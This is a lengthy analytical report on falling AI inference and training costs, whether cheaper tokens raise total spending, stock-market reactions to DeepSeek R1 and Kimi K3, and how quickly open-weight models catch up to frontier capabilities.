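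In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that new, harder tasks often need long outputs, but argued that the cost of any given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and although each token cost more, the total cost was about a third as much. Over a full year, that pace would be about a fivefold fall, the bottom of Denain's range. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

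Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold estimate because OpenAI's chart had only a few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because better reinforcement learning methods can raise the gain from the same compute. But Denain conceded that models may need a minimum size to act as capable general agents, and that small models trained by distillation tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than in real work. If so, the cost of real work falls more slowly than 5- to 10-fold a year.

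Ord and Denain disagree less than they seem to, because Ord considers the newest capability when it first appears and Denain considers the same capability later. A company that always needs the best agent pays the launch price every year, while one that can wait a year pays perhaps a fifth or a tenth of it. In forecasts of when AI will replace a kind of labour, a high launch price therefore adds a delay. If an agent can first do a job at ten times the human cost, Denain's rates make it competitive after 12 to 17 months.

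### Chip sales and data centres

People who argue that cheaper AI has raised total demand usually start with the boom in hardware. S&P Global (2026) expects the AI-related revenue of the companies it follows to reach $1.354 trillion in 2026, up from $468 billion in 2023. Its forecast for 2026 rose by more than $350 billion in a year, mainly because Nvidia kept raising its own forecasts. Forecasters who expected cheaper AI to reduce chip sales were therefore badly wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

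Both figures are good evidence that spending on computing has grown while the price of a given capability has fallen, but they don't show that the fall caused the growth. Companies order chips and build data centres based on the demand they expect, and they use much of the capacity for research and training, as Anthropic does.

Chip rents respond to demand more quickly. In August 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities observed in *Elastic Expectations* that the rent for Nvidia's H100 chips had rebounded while token prices kept falling. The firm called this tentative evidence for the Jevons paradox and warned that the markets are young and opaque. Customers' extra use may well have pushed up rents, but a developer renting chips for a large training run would have the same effect.

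The economist Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo made a stronger claim in June. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, Slok (2026) cited the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index, which had roughly doubled since late 2025 although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Slok described the index as a measure of total spending and called the doubling the "Jevons paradox in action". Citadel, however, plots what appears to be the same index as a measure of token prices. If Citadel is right, customers were paying about twice as much for the average token, probably because they had moved to more expensive models, and the doubling doesn't show how much AI they used. Slok's two figures also cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity under either reading.

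### What businesses pay

Ramp's data reflect actual demand more closely because they record what companies paid. In September 2026 Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the average price per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68. Among the 1% of companies that spend the most on AI per employee, median monthly spending fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Those companies provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, so the two results suggested that cheaper tokens were reducing total spending.

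Ramp's price is an average over everything customers bought, so it falls when sellers cut prices or when buyers switch to cheaper models. In April, Ramp's customers paid $1 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that moved from 80% Opus to 40% Opus would see its average price fall from $0.88 to $0.64, or 27%, with no change in either model's price. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the decline to both causes. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices over the summer, and many companies began steering staff to mid-tier models by default.

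Starting from March also exaggerates the trend. March was the peak for the year, and Ramp's separate price guide gives an average of $0.72 for April. If Ramp calculated both averages the same way, the price fell only 6% between April and September.

The drop in heavy users' spending was even less certain. Ramp warned that many engineers take holidays in August and that estimates for such a small group are volatile. It had also just revised July's figure up from about $7,400 to almost $8,000 to include late transactions, while August's was still a first estimate. If late transactions raised August's figure by as much, the true drop was under 3%.

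*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending recovered from the drop and reached a new peak in October, when the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee, 9% more than in September. SemiAnalysis had judged that revenue from the heaviest customers faced very little risk for the rest of the year, and so far it has been right.

October also allows a rough estimate of the elasticity. The average price fell 21% in about a month, while customers' spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Customers therefore bought 27 to 29% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of 1.02 to 1.09. One month is far too short to measure a long-run response, and some of the increase would have happened without a price cut. Still, fixed budgets would produce an elasticity near 1, because a company that spends its whole budget buys more tokens when the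 price falls but pays the same total. Budgets have become more common since the spring. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber capped employees' AI use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months.

Axios also reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees by token use because some were running throwaway tasks to raise their rank. These tokens count as demand in any usage data, although nobody wanted the output.

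Cheaper AI will probably keep raising total spending only if it becomes worth buying for new kinds of work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how lower costs bring in tasks that weren't worth doing before. In Ramp's data, for example, customer support's share of the spending that could be assigned to a department grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Engineering still accounts for 72%, and its spending has fallen from its summer peak even though its use of AI has risen.

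People's time may also limit token use. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, Sunday would account for about 14% of weekly tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of tokens among American businesses using Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. The figure may not apply to consumers or to AI companies' own agents. But if employees still have to start and check most of the work, their working hours limit how much a price cut can increase token use.

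## Stock market reactions to cheap models

Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI, so its share price depends partly on whether cheaper AI leads customers to buy more computing or less. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, a one-day record. Reinicke's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reports that the shares then stood 58% above their level after the fall. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode a "massive overreaction".

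In finance, an overreaction is a price move that later reverses without any new information to explain the reversal. If a share price falls and later rises, that doesn't prove the fall was an overreaction. Suppose a share is worth $100 if a company's customers keep buying and $50 if they stop, and some news raises the chance that they stop from zero to 30%. The right price falls from $100 to $85. There is still a 70% chance that the customers keep buying and the price returns to $100. That rise would come from learning what the customers did, so $85 would still have been the right price on the day of the news. Most shares rise over a typical year anyway, because investors expect a return for holding them.

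A reversal within days or weeks is better evidence, because less has happened in between to explain it.

### The January 2025 sell-off

In late December 2024, DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in its report on V3, the model R1 is built on. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, a holiday for US markets. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared that release with a later Chinese release and found that prices moved mainly between Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January.

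On the Monday, Broadcom, another chip company, also fell about 17%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost over 9% in its worst day since 2020, according to *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* (McKenna, 2025). Electricity producers that hoped to supply data centres, such as Vistra and Constellation, fell too. The broader S&P 500 lost only 1.5%, and health care and consumer staples held up best. By Tuesday afternoon Nvidia had regained over 6%, but the chip index had barely risen.

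The cost figure had by then been public for a month, so investors could have sold in December if they had thought it mattered on its own. R1 probably made the figure look more important. V3 was a good general model, but R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, at a far lower price. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, so other companies could host it and compete on price.

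Attention took time to build as well. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Apple's US download chart on Sunday 26 January, and Google searches for the company peaked two days later, according to *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025). *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also puts the peak of public attention a week after the release. Much of the news therefore spread over a weekend, when the stock market was closed, and investors acted on it together on Monday morning. Some who had known about V3 for weeks may have sold only because they expected others to.

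The delay makes the fall harder to interpret. Anyone who thinks investors overreacted to the $5.6 million figure has to explain why it caused no sell-off in December. Investors also had other reasons for caution that Monday. In its market summary, CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, cited an upcoming Federal Reserve interest-rate decision and a week of large earnings reports.

### The argument for selling Nvidia

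The case for selling had four steps:

1. R1 matches the best American models.
2. DeepSeek trained it for $5.6 million.
3. Other companies can do the same.
4. They will therefore buy fewer chips.

In the scores published at its release, R1 was about level with o1, the best model on sale, on mathematics and science, and clearly ahead of the general-purpose models in wide use.

The $5.6 million was a poor measure of what the model cost, because it covered only the final training run of V3. Analysts said so almost at once. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quotes Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird, who called DeepSeek's costs and those of a model built from scratch "not remotely comparable". The gap was still large when only final runs were compared. Stanford's estimates, which Taboga cites, are $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192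 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or 14 to 34 times DeepSeek's figure. Part of that gap is ordinary progress, since all three models were older than V3. But a weaker version of the second step was true, because training a model of this quality had become much cheaper.

Other companies could probably copy DeepSeek's methods, because it had described many of them. Analysts at Oppenheimer expected the big cloud companies to adopt its techniques for running models if they proved sound. But copying doesn't clearly strengthen the case for selling. Kahn (2025) points out in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, while xAI had a cluster of 100,000 better ones. A company with 50 times the hardware can use the same methods to train a much stronger model, and has good reason to.

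The last step was the weakest because it assumed that companies wanted a fixed amount of AI and would keep the savings. On the day of the sell-off, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that cheaper AI would raise total use of computing. Kahn added that reasoning models give better answers with more computing and quicker answers on faster chips, so R1 was partly a reason to buy Nvidia's products.

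Chip purchases then rose. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. On OpenRouter, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 64% of tokens when R1 appeared and 23% in July 2026, but the number of tokens they processed grew nearly 40-fold. Cheap models may not have caused this growth, but the predicted fall in chip purchases hadn't happened eighteen months after R1's release.

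### What a 17% fall implied

A simple calculation turns the fall into a change in beliefs. Suppose that investors feared one bad outcome, in which Nvidia would lose a fraction L of its value, and that V is the company's value if the outcome never happens. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, then:

share price = V × (1 − p × L)

If investors had ignored the risk before the sell-off, p started at zero, and the new probability equals the fall in price divided by L. If the feared outcome would have halved Nvidia's value, the probability rose by 0.17 ÷ 0.5, or 34 percentage points. If investors had already given it a 20% chance, the same fall means a rise of about 31 points. The result depends much more on how bad the feared outcome was:

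| Value lost if the fear comes true | Implied rise in its probability |
|---|---|
| 25% | 68 points |
| 50% | 34 points |
| 75% | 23 points |
| 100% | 17 points |

On the assumption of a halving, Tuesday's rebound of 6% cut the rise to about 24 points.

A 34% chance is high for an argument with four steps, because every step has to hold. If the steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 76%, given the ones before it. If an investor instead gave 90% to R1 matching the frontier, 80% to the weaker claim about cost and 90% to others copying it, reaching 34% would require a chance of about 52% that chip purchases would then fall far enough to halve Nvidia's value. That looks too high, since developers had used earlier efficiency gains to build better models instead of cutting their budgets.

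However, investors didn't need to fear a disaster. A standard formula for valuing a share is:

share price = next year's payout to shareholders ÷ (required yearly return − yearly growth)

If the required return is 3 percentage points above expected long-run growth, the share sells for 33 times next year's payout. Lowering expected growth by 0.6 points widens the gap to 3.6 points and cuts the price by 17%. On this reading, investors only slightly lowered their expectations for the distant future, and the price fell a lot because most of a fast-growing company's value comes from distant payouts. We can't tell from the price alone which reading is right.

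The halving example also helps explain the 58% rise. A price that had fallen from $100 to $83 would return to $100 once the fear had completely gone, a gain of 20%. Later news about capital spending is a good explanation for the remaining gain, from $100 to about $131. Before the sell-off, the research service Bloomberg Intelligence had said that large technology companies' capital spending could reach $200 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion. The two groups of companies may not match exactly, but the forecast that investors doubted when they sold in January was clearly too low.

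Investors probably misjudged chip demand, and the argument people gave at the time makes the size of the fall hard to justify. That doesn't prove an overreaction in the finance sense. The best evidence for one is that Nvidia recovered nearly a third of its loss on Tuesday with little hard news. But analysts had published objections in the meantime that some investors may not have considered before, and other chip shares barely recovered.

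### Why some selling made sense

In January 2025, nobody knew whether AI companies would earn enough to pay for the chips they were buying, and this was still uncertain in 2026. Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest technology companies expected to roughly double their capital spending that year, and argue that they risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. News that a rival could offer a similar product at a small fraction of the price was a good reason to expect lower profits for chip buyers. If those profits fall, the companies may eventually have to spend less, even if people use far more AI.

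Nvidia could also have lost value while total demand for computing grew. According to Kahn, it held more than 80% of the market for AI chips in data centres, largely because its chips are the best for training large models. Its lead was smaller in chips for running models, where AMD, Groq, Google and Amazon all competed. If R1 meant that more AI spending would go on running models than on training them, Nvidia could end up with a smaller share of a larger market.

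Investors' holdings were also concentrated. According to CME Group's summary, the American AI companies had accounted for a huge share of the US market's rise. A pension fund that owned an index therefore had a large bet on AI, and would lose on many shares at once if the bet failed. Investors usually pay less for shares with that kind of risk, so a share can fall further than the change in probability alone justifies. If the feared outcome was a halving, the 34 points should therefore be treated as an upper limit on how much the typical investor's beliefs moved.

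Angelo Zino, an analyst at CFRA Research, said the next day that the moves made sense but their size perhaps did not. This is reasonable, although it is hard to say how large the moves should have been.

### Event studies of model releases

Economists measure how news affects shares with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and subtract that from what the shares did around the event:

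abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Adding up the daily figures gives the effect over a few days. The method works poorly when the news moves the whole market, as it did here, because the market's fall already includes part of the effect.

Zhao applied this to R1 over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. American companies that had discussed generative AI in their earnings calls, but didn't make AI models or the hardware for them, gained 1.2% relative to those that hadn't. The gain was worth about $200 billion across 733 companies. Makers of AI models and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Cheaper AI should help companies that use it and hurt companies that sell it, so the pattern suggests that investors were thinking about the economics and not only panicking. Taboga's figures fit this. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips and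 gives its models away, rose 1.9% while Nvidia fell 17%.

Zhao also checked for overreaction, which in finance means a price move that later reverses. The companies that use AI kept gaining over the following two weeks and the following month. The check didn't cover companies that sell AI, so it leaves open whether Nvidia's fall was excessive.

Most releases of leading models have been good news for AI-related shares. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers. They ranked companies by how closely their shares follow the growth in AI use on OpenRouter. In the five days after a release by one of the five big developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or 0.9% after further adjustments. Releases by the other developers had weaker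 effects.

The study's results are little help in judging the market's reaction in January 2025. Exposure in the study isn't the same as making AI hardware. The chipmaker AMD, for example, is among the companies with the most negative exposure. We also can't learn much about any single release from an average over 29 of them.

Bond market reactions are more puzzling. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) expanded the sample to 47 releases by adding more open-weight models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open-weight ones, so the effects cancelled out. Investors may expect open-weight models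 to spread the gains from AI differently, but release dates may also have coincided with unrelated news. Björkegren's results for share prices were too noisy to support a conclusion.

None of these studies can show whether investors systematically overreact to cheap models. If a chipmaker's shares usually move about 12% in a month for unrelated reasons, and typically regain 6% in the month after an overreaction, researchers would need about 16 similar sell-offs to distinguish that rebound from chance. There have been only a few.

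### Later episodes

The closest parallel to January 2025 came on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Newspapers compared it with R1, and the main American indexes fell by almost the same amounts. The losses within them were very different:

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
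| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

K3 wasn't especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, which was 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4.5, which were already on sale but scored somewhat lower. Taboga interprets K3 as news about competition, since one more company could now sell a leading model at the going price. That would explain why Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell similar models and little else, lost the most, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost about 1%.

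K3 probably caused only a small part of the chip shares' losses. Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* reported that the chip index was down about 8.5% for the week before Friday's trading, and linked the mood to a worsening ceasefire between the United States and Iran. The index fell another 1.6% on Friday, according to Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf in *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*. Taboga dates K3's release to Thursday, while *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) dates it to Friday. If American investors learned of K3 only after Thursday's close, it can explain at most Friday's 1.6%. Even on Taboga's date, nearly half of the week's fall of about 10% came before the release.

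Chip shares kept falling for the rest of July, and the index lost 21% that month, its worst since October 2008 (Vlastelica, 2026, *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*). Worries about whether AI spending would last played a part, but so did borrowed money and South Korea's volatile market. *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the Korean index fell nearly 11% on 28 July, spreading losses to the West. The next day SK Hynix, a Korean memory-chip maker, reported a sixfold rise in quarterly profit, and its shares fell 19% (Axios, 2026, *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks*). OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, during this sell-off, so the cut's effect on share prices is impossible to isolate.

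Chinese chipmakers' shares, by contrast, rose after K3. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp., the country's largest chipmaker, gained as much as 5.4% the following Monday because investors expected competition between developers to increase spending on hardware. Investors had drawn the opposite conclusion about Nvidia in 2025. The expectation of more hardware spending is consistent with Moonshot's experience, as the company stopped taking new subscribers within days because it didn't have enough computing to serve them.

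DeepSeek moved shares again in September 2026, but by much less. Its latest model raised doubts about demand for memory chips, and SK Hynix fell 2.2% and Samsung 3.5% in a day, according to Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026). If the feared drop in demand would halve each company's value, these falls imply that investors raised its probability by about 4 percentage points for SK Hynix and 7 for Samsung. Both stocks were so volatile that summer, however, that falls of this size may be ordinary fluctuation.

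Many cheap models caused no sell-off comparable to R1's. V3 is the clearest case, since its report gave both the low cost and the methods behind it. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models all came out in 2025, and Taboga treats none of them as a market event. Part of the reason may be that investors had come to expect such releases. Share prices move when news differs from what investors already believed, and by mid-2025 anyone who followed the field knew that AI prices were falling by a large factor each year. R1 surprised people who had not been watching that trend, and later releases were less likely to surprise them.

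## How soon others can match a frontier capability

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. An interval like this is a diffusion lag, the time between the first appearance of a capability and its availability from other developers, in open models or on cheap hardware. The lag limits how long a leading company can charge extra for being ahead. For a dangerous capability, it is also the time governments and security teams have to prepare. Measured lags range from two weeks to a year, depending on who is catching up and which test is used to measure it.

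### Measuring the lag

The lag is shortest among the leading companies. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the same method as the Rosetta Stone study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 about three weeks later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 eight weeks after that. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 156.6 on 19 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the companies were roughly level the whole time.

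Open-weight models take months to match a frontier capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each leading open-weight model and found when a publicly sold closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

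Home computers take longer still to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year. The lag may be longer for real work, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. The largest open models are also too big for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and the card in the study has 32 gigabytes of memory.

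All these measures count from the date a company puts a model on sale, which can be long after the capability exists. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in a SemiAnalysis article, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume 114 days between the end of training and the release of Fable 5. Open-weight developers also have delays, but probably shorter ones.

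The lags above also measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's present score, not how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both in July 2026. It found that Chinese models had reached the level US models had about five months earlier. Its trend lines projected that China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after that model's April announcement, and that Moonshot alone would do so on 23 December 2026. Moonshot probably beat that date. By early November, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, on Raschka's index, though the forecast used a different index.

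### The answer depends on the test

Raschka and scaling01 both measured Kimi K3, the model that newspapers compared with R1 in July 2026. Four measures give four different lags:

| Measure | How far Kimi K3 trailed |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 1.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 5 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

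The shortest lag comes from an index that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, which Chinese developers have concentrated on. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose were even more favorable to its model K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking or long documents.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own report put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The difference was mostly in unfamiliar tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, against 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78%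 for GPT-5.5.

CAISI also rates models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 42% of the time.

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which could bias its choice of tests, but it fixed the list before seeing any results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. Public scores seem to overstate how close followers are. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Their own composite puts K3 above Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

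Hacking tests also show a wide gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

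K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a follower can be well behind and still dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers of closed models can monitor and ban users, but nobody can do that with a model that people run on their own machines.

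### How a capability spreads

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked how companies with so much less compute could keep up. A method that helps every company equally doesn't narrow the gap, so followers need something that helps them more than it helps the leaders.

Published methods help leading companies as well as those trying to catch up, since the leaders read open developers' papers. Leaders also publish less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Outsiders can still reconstruct a lot from limited information. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes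 of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Staff take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move to the leading labs as well as away from them, and the leaders pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Cheaper hardware is also available to the leaders. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

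Followers benefit from knowing that a capability is possible, because the leader has already taken the risk that it isn't. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is close to a guess. A follower still has to train its model, which might take three months. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 in 64 days, so it must have already had most of the work under way or improved an existing model.

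Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, most clearly favours followers. About 4 billion tokens, which would have cost under $9,000 at R1's launch price, are enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made the same accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder. Google alleges that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods, Fast Company Middle East reports.

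Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. DeepSeek's own distilled versions of R1 show why the estimate is so loose:

| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter copy | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter copy | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter copy | 83.9% | 33.8% |

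The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on MATH but very little on GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%. Leading labs can also hold back their strongest models so that followers can't copy them, and followers still have to do large amounts of reinforcement learning themselves.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on its training compute:

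performance = f(dollars spent on training compute)

The function f combines hardware and algorithms, and it improves every year. This has an *access effect*, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. It also has a *performance effect*, in which a given budget, including a leader's, buys a better model. Both effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described them for training data.

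Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each spend their own fixed amount on training every year. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches a new capability first, then the medium-sized one, and finally the individual. By then the large company is well past it, so cheaper training spreads old capabilities without ending anyone's lead.

The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, and a bigger budget could hardly improve on that. Much office work may have a similar practical ceiling. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). By contrast, a small lead can win most of the profit in direct contests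 such as financial trading.

An example shows how long the access effect takes. Suppose a company first reaches a capability with a $500 million training run, and a smaller developer can afford $5 million. The cost has to fall 100-fold:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The yearly factors below are the low, middle and high estimates of how fast the necessary compute falls. The last column also includes the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips.

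| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years, algorithms only | Years, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Older cases are nearer the slow end of the range. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year, including hardware improvements. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies a fall of 3.2-fold a year.

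Meanwhile, if the cost of the leader's training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, its newest run costs about $12.5 billion after 2.6 years. The small developer has by then matched the old capability, but its budget has fallen from 1/100 of the leader's to 1/2,500.

The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability doesn't belong in this formula, because it measures what customers pay for an answer, not what developers pay to train a model. Using it would give 1.8 years, which looks reasonable, so the mistake is easy to miss. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, that did not make it possible for anyone else to train Luna for a fifth of the cost. A leader can also distil its own large model into a small one and sell that cheaply, which doesn't help a rival that has neither model.

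Open-weight models have caught up in months because their developers spend more than $5 million. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and came within two points of GPT-5's index score less than six months later. At the 6-fold annual rate, the compute needed to match a capability would take 15 months to fall tenfold. Catch-up is probably much faster than that, and distillation and practice on benchmarks probably also helped close the gap.

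Once one developer matches a capability and publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use it that day, even if they could not have afforded to train it. The lag between frontier and open-weight models therefore depends on decisions by a few companies, and those decisions can change. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but in 2026 Meta did not release the weights of its Muse Spark model. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1.

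### Predictions that went wrong

In June 2023 an investor in India asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a small team with $10 million could build a serious language model. Altman answered that competing with OpenAI on training was hopeless, but that the team should try anyway. Eighteen months later DeepSeek released V3, whose final training run cost $5.6 million. Cloutier and colleagues gave it a composite score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Altman was wrong that nobody on a much smaller budget could come close. His answer was more accurate for a total budget of $10 million, since DeepSeek's servers alone cost far more than that.

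A Google engineer had made the opposite mistake a month earlier, in a leaked memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open models. The engineer wrote that hobbyists were doing things with $100 and small models that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a huge one. Many of the memo's examples were models that hobbyists had trained on chatbot answers, and these models copied the chatbots' style better than their abilities. Two months later Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 39.9 on the same composite, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024.

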